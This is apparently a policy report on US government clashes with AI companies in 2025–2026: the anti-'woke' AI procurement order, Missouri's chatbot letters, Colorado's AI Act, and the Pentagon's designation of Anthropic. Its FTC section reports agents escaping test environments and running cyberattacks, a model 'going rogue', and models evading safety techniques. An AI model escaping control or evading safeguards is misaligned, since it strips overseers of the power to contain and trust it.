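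The Pentagon set its policy sooner, on January 9, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. In a passage reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, he banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, and rejected models whose usage policies limit lawful military applications. Such limits were the issue in the department's later dispute with Anthropic. A critic on the *Tech leader* page asked what objectivity would mean in judging an adversary's intentions. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the department's buyers did not receive standard contract language on the two principles until October 20, and that they may adapt it to each purchase.

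The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the catalog contracts that many agencies buy from, had the most trouble turning the principles into enforceable terms. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compared the first two drafts of GSA's clause and found that the second was stricter only in its duty on bias. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the second draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). GSA then backed down, as *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) described.

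| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Clause in force from October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the model follows the two principles | Ensure that it follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make it factual, accurate and objective |
| Ideology | No manipulation in favor of dogmas, with DEI as the example | No manipulation in favor of any "ideological dogma" | Ban on partisan judgments mostly gone |
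| Government testing | Unannounced, with undisclosed benchmarks | The same | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Removal costs after termination for cause | Contractor potentially liable | Liable up to a cap set for each contract | Liable up to 25 percent of the order |

The government also kept the right to suspend a model at any time. That gives officials a lot of discretion, because they choose what to test for and the clause doesn't define an ideological answer. But no agency appears to have publicly refused or canceled a contract because a model was too left-wing. So far the order has changed the wording of contracts and their accompanying paperwork. GSA's final wording is much closer to an ordinary promise of quality than to Trump's original complaint.

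### Missouri's letters about Trump

In letters dated July 9, 2025, two weeks before Trump's order, the office of Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, asked Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to explain their chatbots' answers about the president. The letters did not concern a government purchase.

His main evidence was one prompt, in which MRC Free Speech America, a project of a conservative media watchdog, asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported that Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last, Grok and DeepSeek ranked him best, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer. Yet the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025), lists Copilot among the three that rated Trump "dead last" and told the company to account for that answer. The Missouri Attorney General's Office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights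 To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, names the same three chatbots as MRC's report.

Bailey also accused chatbots of "barely concealed radical rhetoric" about the country's founding. Reason, a libertarian magazine, pointed out that he gave no examples.

Bailey argued under Missouri's Merchandising Practices Act, which bars false advertising and misrepresentation, that companies were deceiving consumers by presenting chatbots as neutral sources of fact. This could be a good claim against a company that advertised neutrality and secretly tuned its model to favor a party. But the letter to Microsoft quotes no advertisement, and a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is closer to an opinion than to a fact about a product.

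He added that the companies might lose the federal immunity of "neutral publishers" if their answers were biased. He seems to have meant Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what other people post and does not require neutrality. Whether it covers text that a chatbot writes is an open question that depends on who created the text, not on its politics.

The letters made four requests:

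- whether the company had ever designed its algorithms to treat people differently because of their politics;
- whether it had reason to believe that they did so in practice;
- all documents on suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a "curated" response;
- all records on why the chatbot ranked Trump unfavorably, or favored certain narratives about the nation's founding.

The press release called this a "formal demand", but the letter asked for "voluntary compliance". Bailey had not used a civil investigative demand, which a company can't simply ignore.

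No publicly known lawsuit followed. In its review of 2025, the Missouri Attorney General's Office, by then under Catherine Hanaway, listed its notable investigations, including one into Google and Meta over suppressed speech and firearm content, but did not mention the chatbot letters. This does not prove that Missouri dropped the matter, because an office can leave an open inquiry out of its highlights. MRC Free Speech America (2025) promoted the inquiry, telling its readers that its reports had led to an investigation.

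Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* noted that Bailey had not written to Elon Musk's xAI, although its chatbot, Grok, had just been calling itself "MechaHitler". Later that year the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested how well six models detect antisemitism and other extremism. Anthropic's Claude came first with 80 points, ChatGPT second with 57 and Grok last with 21, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*. Bailey could not have known those scores in July, but the MechaHitler posts were news around the world. His decision to leave out xAI is hard to explain if his concern was antisemitism, but it makes sense if his concern was how chatbots rank Trump, since Grok had ranked him well.

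### Do chatbots lean left?

A complaint about political slant can be true even when the case built on it is weak, and researchers have much better evidence of slant than a single prompt. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 24 chatbots eleven political questionnaires, and most of the chatbots scored left of center.

Questionnaires are a seriously flawed way to test models' political views, however. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models often answer differently when they can write freely than when they must pick an option, and that small changes in wording can also change the result. Questionnaires also don't resemble ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot to fill in a political quiz.

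Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). They had about 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions, which produced about 180,000 judgments. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, though Republicans thought it was stronger. People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers more neutral, so companies can probably reduce perceived slant fairly easily.

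In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models responded equally well to 1,350 pairs of requests for the same help, written from opposing political perspectives. Two Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored between 94 and 97 percent, GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 percent. Anthropic designed the test and used Claude as the grader, so its own models' scores deserve some suspicion.

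The complaint therefore had a basis when Trump and Bailey acted on it. But the order forbids slanting a model on purpose, and a slant that readers notice could instead come from the text the model learned from or the preferences of the people who rated its answers. On some questions an accurate answer will look partisan, and then the order's two principles conflict. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the numbers are poor evidence about the chatbots of December 2026.

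The measurements also fit Missouri's list of targets badly. Google received a letter although its models did well in both of the later studies.

### Colorado and algorithmic discrimination

Democrats' own complaint about biased AI concerns automated decisions more than what chatbots say. A hiring or lending system may turn down members of one group more often without good reason, and applicants may never learn that software was involved. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the broadest state attempt to deal with this, covered "high-risk" systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, health care or finance. The law firm Proskauer (2026) lists the act's main duties as risk-management programs, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures about algorithmic discrimination. A violation counted as an unfair or deceptive trade practice.

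A change that one party sees as a remedy can look like an offense to the other. A developer that adjusts a model to even out results between racial groups might be complying with Colorado's act, but in the 2025 order Trump counted the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI. Vought's guidance also lets agencies ask vendors about any change they made to comply with a government other than the federal one, which would include changes made for Colorado.

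The act never took effect. Colorado first delayed it from February 1 to June 30, 2026. On April 9, xAI sued, arguing that the act would force it to "promote the state's ideological views", particularly on racial justice, according to PYMNTS. xAI based the suit on free speech, due process, equal protection and the limits on a state's power over interstate commerce (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026).

The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. It argued that the act violated equal protection in two ways, by compelling developers to discriminate and by permitting discrimination that promotes diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). This was the administration's first court action against a state AI law. Trump had singled out the Colorado law in December as an example of ideological bias, but it was also the broadest such law,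 so a government worried only about the burden on business might have chosen it too.

A magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI act on April 27 at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that they asked for the pause because legislators might soon change the act. The judge did not decide whether the act was constitutional. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the suspension as the court blocking the law, which can give the wrong impression.

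On May 14 Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed a replacement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes it as more procedural. Developers must give technical documentation to the businesses that use their tools, and those businesses must notify consumers, explain adverse decisions and offer correction and human review.

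The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it. HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI had 28 days after any new law to amend its complaint or ask for an injunction. EPIC objects that the new law exempts many industries and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

The federal lawsuit probably sped up the retreat, but Colorado's Democrats were already divided. Polis had supported the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and Weiser had opposed it.

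### Speech and purchasing

The main legal objection to officials trying to change a chatbot's politics is based on the First Amendment. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that Bailey could not threaten companies with a consumer-protection case to change how their products "speak about or rank President Trump". She relied on *Vullo*, the 2024 ruling that officials may not use regulatory power to suppress views. Missouri had itself sued the Biden administration for pressing social networks to remove posts. The Supreme Court reversed a lower court's ruling in that suit and sent the case back because the plaintiffs had not shown that they had standing.

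Evelyn Douek of Stanford called Bailey's theory "performatively ridiculous" but thought it might work. Such letters can turn up embarrassing internal emails, and a company may find it cheaper to appease an official than to fight him. If so, the weakness of the legal case protects companies less than it seems to.

Trump's order is easier to defend because it governs what the government buys, and no company has a right to a federal contract on its own terms. An agency that wants a tool for summarizing reports can insist on accuracy and refuse one that produces moral commentary, just as it can specify the contents of a training manual.

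In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may set conditions on the work it pays for, but may not use its money to control what recipients say outside that work. That distinction is harder to apply to AI because companies often sell the same underlying model to everyone. Trump told agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" his principles, and a company might find it simplest to retrain its model for all its customers. It could instead give the government a separate system prompt, which the disclosure option and GSA's "reasonable efforts" clause both make easier. The order is probably lawful if officials apply it only to the product they receive. An agency that rejected a company because its public chatbot had criticized the president would have a much weaker legal case.

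xAI's argument against Colorado was also about compelled speech, this time with a Democratic state as the censor. It is more persuasive for a chatbot's answers than for software that rejects job applicants, because the law has long treated discrimination in hiring as conduct.

### What officials asked about dangerous capabilities

Catastrophic risk has hardly featured in this dispute. Trump's 2025 order has no requirement on biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It mentions catastrophe only once, when it complains about an AI model that said nobody should "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Bailey's four requests concerned political treatment, and Colorado's act was about discrimination in individual decisions.

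An agency could learn about dangerous capabilities from the federal paperwork, because the model summaries that Vought required usually describe known risks. But he mentioned vendors disclosing red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) only in connection with bias. He also listed safety filters among the things an agency might examine for political slant, though the same filters may stop a model from helping with a weapon.

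GSA's first draft could have seriously harmed safety. It barred AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of the company's own policies, and Pullin and colleagues had warned that this would affect products with built-in safety guardrails. GSA removed that provision in June. The October clause, which grew out of the dispute over "woke" AI, gives officials a modest way to look into dangerous behavior if they choose to use it. Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's guardrails, and the government may test for "safety" as well as bias.

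In 2026, after OpenAI's tests had led to hacking, Missouri joined a coalition of attorneys general led by Iowa. The Iowa Attorney General's Office said the coalition wanted OpenAI to stop those tests until it could show that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way".

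## Was Anthropic singled out for its views on AI safety?

On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the firm a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". He was objecting to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its chatbot, Claude, for two purposes, not to the chatbot's politics. Anthropic had explained its refusal publicly. Because the company then sued, judges had to examine the government's motives, which usually stay hidden.

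### Two limits on military use

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

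In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

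Anthropic's argument about weapons is a supplier's warning about the limits of its product, which any customer should want to hear. Its argument about surveillance is closer to a political opinion about what the law should forbid. A government has a fair reason to resist restrictions based on such an opinion, since voters elect legislators, not Anthropic, to decide what the law forbids.

Defense Secretary Hegseth made roughly this point when he met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide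 Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the department would be calling Claude a danger to national security in one case and essential to it in the other.

Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Trump posted his order the next afternoon. He gave some agencies six months to phase out Claude and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He ordered the designation and said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within a week the Treasury had cut off Claude, and the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had canceled, suspended or blocked it.

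### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth signed the formal papers on March 3, relying on two statutes that Anthropic (2026) distinguished in its appeal brief. The case went to two courts because of the difference between these statutes.

The first is section 3252 of the military code, which Congress wrote in 2010 because it was concerned about a globalized technology industry. It covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. A company can challenge the decision in a federal trial court, and Anthropic did so in California.

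The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of a supply-chain risk refers to "any person" rather than an adversary and covers manipulation as well as sabotage. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond, but an agency can act first in an urgent national security case. Challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

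The department's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Michael, dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also said the risk had grown from a manageable business problem into an "unacceptable national security threat". By his account, Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought a role in approving operations, and begun acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

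Government lawyers later defended a much narrower restriction than Hegseth had announced. They told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley. Contractors could even use it under a general license to write software for a national-security system, unless the department separately told them not to.

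### Selective enforcement and retaliation

A company that accuses the government of singling it out can make two main constitutional arguments. One is selective enforcement, which courts judge under the two-part *Armstrong* standard. They presume that officials acted properly, so the company needs clear evidence to show otherwise.

Anthropic would have trouble showing that the government spared other companies in the same position. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Hegseth punished none of the several rivals with similar technology. But according to Hegseth, those rivals had not objected to the uses that Anthropic ruled out. If a court compared companies by their willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms, it might find that no other company was in Anthropic's position.

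Anthropic relied instead on the other argument, retaliation against speech, which does not require a comparison with anyone else. Lin applied a test that requires the company to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If the company proves all three, the government has to show that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it lawfully could have.

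When the government acts as a customer, courts use a more lenient test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which weighs the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in getting its work done. So the result depends largely on whether the government was choosing a supplier or punishing a company.

The weak point in Anthropic's argument is that refusing to sign a contract isn't the same as speaking. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) accepted that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically retaliation for speech. But it treated Trump's and Hegseth's words, such as "WOKE COMPANY" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", as near-admissions that they were partly reacting to what Anthropic expressed.

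### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Lin, who had temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the company's public argument about AI in war and surveillance was protected speech, even though it grew out of a contract negotiation. The government did not dispute that its response would deter others.

In assessing motive, she relied heavily on timing and on what officials wrote. Nobody in the government had described Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei's statement, before anyone had made the findings the law requires. Michael's memo then cited Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason to distrust it.

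The government replied, reasonably, that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. It also pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment until he turned down the contract term. Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years while the department praised Claude and gave the company security clearances, so the restrictions alone could not explain the sudden alarm.

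She also noted that the government now feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what it signed, and concluded that accepting the term would not have prevented the designation. This second answer is less convincing, because Hegseth had told Anthropic on February 24 how to avoid the designation and probably would have been satisfied if it had agreed.

The technical evidence was much more one-sided. Anthropic showed that it cannot see, change or shut down a model after the department installs it, and nobody contradicted this. The department and its cloud providers test every new model first. By the summer, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, which was Michael's main fear. It relied instead on the general opacity of AI and its own loss of trust in the company.

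The breadth of the response also weakened the government's case. Trump's ban covered agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth's covered private business that had nothing to do with the military. Lin reasoned that this went beyond what a customer can do, so the *Pickering* test did not apply, although she thought Anthropic would win under it as well. She also pointed to the government's continued interest in the company. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news outlets reported at about the same time that the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

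Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by damaging the company's reputation and its right to compete for contracts without first letting it respond. She did not order anyone to buy Claude, and wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued against Lin's decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He agreed that companies may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical tool. This concern is a good reason to replace Anthropic as a supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid a defense contractor from using Claude in its commercial work.

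### The appeals ruling

Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas concluded that the Department of War had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national-security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

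The judges had hinted at this in their questions at the May hearing. Katsas suggested that even setting aside "all the crazy rhetoric" and the fear of a remote kill switch, the government would still worry that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

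Only the loss of trust can explain why the Pentagon designated Anthropic and not its rivals. Unpredictability can justify caution about Claude, but the rivals' models are also opaque. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and described an "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations.

Some distrust of this kind is legitimate. A general who suspects that a supplier will keep adding conditions has a practical problem, even if the supplier never speaks to the press. But the distrust could also come from resentment of public criticism, and Michael's memo gave both reasons together. The panel concluded that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not from its speech, as summarized in the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

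### Why the courts disagreed

| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Government actions under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings, and the section 3252 designation | The designation under the 2018 act |
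| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of contract terms |
| Deference to the Pentagon | Limited, because officials' conduct contradicted the stated fear | Extensive |
| Result | Unlawful on most claims | Lawful, by 2–1 |

The statutes explain part of the difference. One refers to an "adversary", a hard label to apply to an American company with a top-secret clearance, while the 2018 act refers to a "person", which obviously covers a company. The 2018 act also has an exception for urgent cases, which gave the government a better defense for acting before Anthropic could respond.

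The difference in scope between the two cases also mattered. Lin judged a ban covering the whole government and an attempted boycott, and their excessive reach was some of her best evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower decision about the Pentagon's own supply chain. A judge could, without contradiction, find Trump's order retaliatory and think the Pentagon was entitled to remove Claude from its own systems.

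The courts disagreed about the cause of the designation and about how much deference the government was owed, though both considered Michael's memo and both ruled on constitutional and statutory claims. The D.C. Circuit had shown its approach in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military technology during an active conflict. In September, Katsas treated balancing the risks of new technology as the secretary's job. Lin agreed that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she concluded from officials' actions that they had not really believed Anthropic was a saboteur.

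Politics may have influenced the judges too. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin. But George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, who dissented, so the judges did not simply vote by party.

In the appeal, fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, and 149 former judges together with a democracy group. Only Thayer filed one for the Pentagon. This imbalance is weak evidence of who was right on the law, but the OpenAI and Google employees opposed the designation even though their firms compete with Anthropic and stood to gain its contracts.

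### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarized the wider warning that other American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

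Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words told "a different story" about the threats it had in mind. The objection has some force, because a law against supply-chain sabotage is an odd way to handle a disagreement over contract terms. But judges who read statutes by their text will answer that Congress chose broad words, and that a narrower purpose in committee reports does not change what those words mean.

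The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 act, even though Lin struck down the other designation.

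If "views on AI safety" includes the two limits, then the Pentagon came close to acknowledging that it singled out Anthropic for its views. It designated the company for holding to a position on what AI can safely and properly do, and no rival received the same treatment. The narrower dispute in the courts is whether officials punished the company for stating that position in public as well as for acting on it. The evidence that they did is strong for the bans that Trump and Hegseth announced on February 27. It is more mixed for the exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems, which the department might have wanted even without a grudge against the company.

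### Export controls

The Commerce Department also had a dispute with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reported that the company's IPO filing listed the possible return of Commerce export controls among its open conflicts with Washington. By late October, the controls had evidently lapsed, or Commerce had lifted or suspended them.

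Export controls usually aim to keep a technology away from a foreign power, which is a different concern from distrust of the company that makes it. If Commerce was worried about what a model can do, it should have restricted equally capable rival models too. Testing that explanation requires checking whether it did, which the company's warning does not establish. On its own, the episode is weak evidence that the administration was hostile to Anthropic's opinions.

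### The FTC investigation

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is a better test of equal treatment because it covers more than one company. On September 30 the agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), which also says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported AI agents escaping from test environments and carrying out cyberattacks.

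These incidents give the FTC a nonpolitical reason to investigate. A company that tells customers its agents are under control when they are not may be deceiving them. But *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so that incident may explain why the agency pressed harder in the fall, but not why it started investigating.

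The FTC's inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR is an unlikely defendant because it sells no chatbot to the public and the FTC has limited power over nonprofits. It makes much more sense as a witness, because it has studied the companies' models closely and may have evidence about whether their safety claims are true. The FTC can demand documents from people it does not suspect of wrongdoing. A less friendly interpretation is that the agency wants to put pressure on the small community that warns about AI risk, which includes Anthropic and METR. OpenAI's inclusion in the inquiry counts against that interpretation, but answering a demand that a large company can hand to its lawyers would still be a heavy burden for METR.

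The FTC sent its first known demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that a spokesperson had confirmed them on October 15. *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that each company received 50 pages of requests for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

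On October 26 the agency went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching investors on one of the largest share offerings in history. Curi wrote that the administration's focus on Anthropic "appears to confirm" the company's warning that it would face disproportionate scrutiny.

Her own reporting supports a more cautious conclusion. The spokesperson also told her that individuals at other AI companies had received demands to testify, and the FTC had said that more organizations would get demands later. OpenAI had received a document demand as long as Anthropic's. It also had a working relationship with the administration, having announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. If the FTC had only wanted to punish Anthropic, it would not have needed to investigate OpenAI as well.

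The publicity is harder to excuse. The FTC is usually secretive, but its spokesperson named Anthropic on the most sensitive day of the company's share offering and did not name the other companies whose staff had to testify. The timing may be a coincidence, and the spokesperson may have named Anthropic only because a reporter asked about it. Even so, a court would rarely correct this kind of unequal treatment, because the damage to a share offering happens long before a judge could rule.

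Anthropic could raise retaliation as a defense if the FTC went to court to enforce its demands. A similar argument succeeded in August 2025, when a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, as probable retaliation for its reporting about Elon Musk's social network X. The FTC appealed. Anthropic's argument would be weaker, because the FTC could cite OpenAI's 50 pages and the security incidents as evidence that it would have made the same demands of a company that had never criticized anyone.

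### How far the president controls the FTC

Trump's hostility to Anthropic is stronger evidence of the FTC's motives if he controls the agency. Congress designed the commission to be partly independent. No more than three of its five commissioners can belong to the same party, and the statute lets a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

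Trump has removed most of this independence in practice. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to coordinate their priorities with the White House and to follow his and the attorney general's interpretation of the law. In March 2025 he dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of the statute's three grounds for removal. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. In September 2025, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while the case continued, and agreed to consider whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

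After that order, a commissioner who defied the White House had good reason to expect dismissal. With the Democrats removed, no commissioner from the other party could object internally to the choice of a target or publish a dissent. Only two commissioners took part in the FTC's July 2026 vote on its statement about state AI laws.

The power to fire commissioners does not prove that Trump chose this investigation. Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC confirmed the investigation one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. Trump had just celebrated the industry's promises and might not have wanted his consumer agency to announce an investigation into two of the industry's leading companies the next morning. But he could also have seen the investigation as a way to make companies keep those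 promises. The FTC's loss of independence mainly makes its motives harder to trust. An independent commission could have sent Anthropic the same demands and attracted much less suspicion.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its share-offering papers on the same day as the FTC's demand for testimony. In a passage that Stanciuc quotes from Politico, the company wrote that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". It warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", and said it could face enforcement that similar rivals might escape. The company did not name Trump, who had attacked Amodei online again in September. It said it expected to continue its political advocacy.

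Investors can sue a company for leaving out an important risk, so lawyers list almost everything that could go wrong. The warning therefore shows that Anthropic considered selective treatment a serious possibility, but it isn't independent evidence that this had happened. The events it mentions, especially the Pentagon's designation, are much stronger evidence.

The same papers give regulators a legitimate reason to pay special attention to Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques. A consumer-protection agency that read those statements and did not ask questions would be neglecting its job. It would have the same reason to question any other developer with similar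 models, including one that said less about the danger. The FTC's promised demands to other organizations will therefore be the best evidence of whether it selects companies for the risk their models pose or for how much they talk about that risk.

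## Why did child protection become a main ground for action against AI companies?

On October 14, 2026, forty state attorneys general from both parties asked a bankruptcy court to protect children and other users in any sale of Character.AI, whose chatbots play friends, celebrities and therapists, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The same day, eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, sued OpenAI over its chatbot in their own state courts. Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas and West Virginia joined both actions. Most attorneys general will therefore act to protect children, but far fewer have sued a frontier developer, and those who did also asked for limits on how OpenAI builds its models.

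### Why the issue suits attorneys general

Child-safety cases have victims whom voters and jurors can picture. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October.

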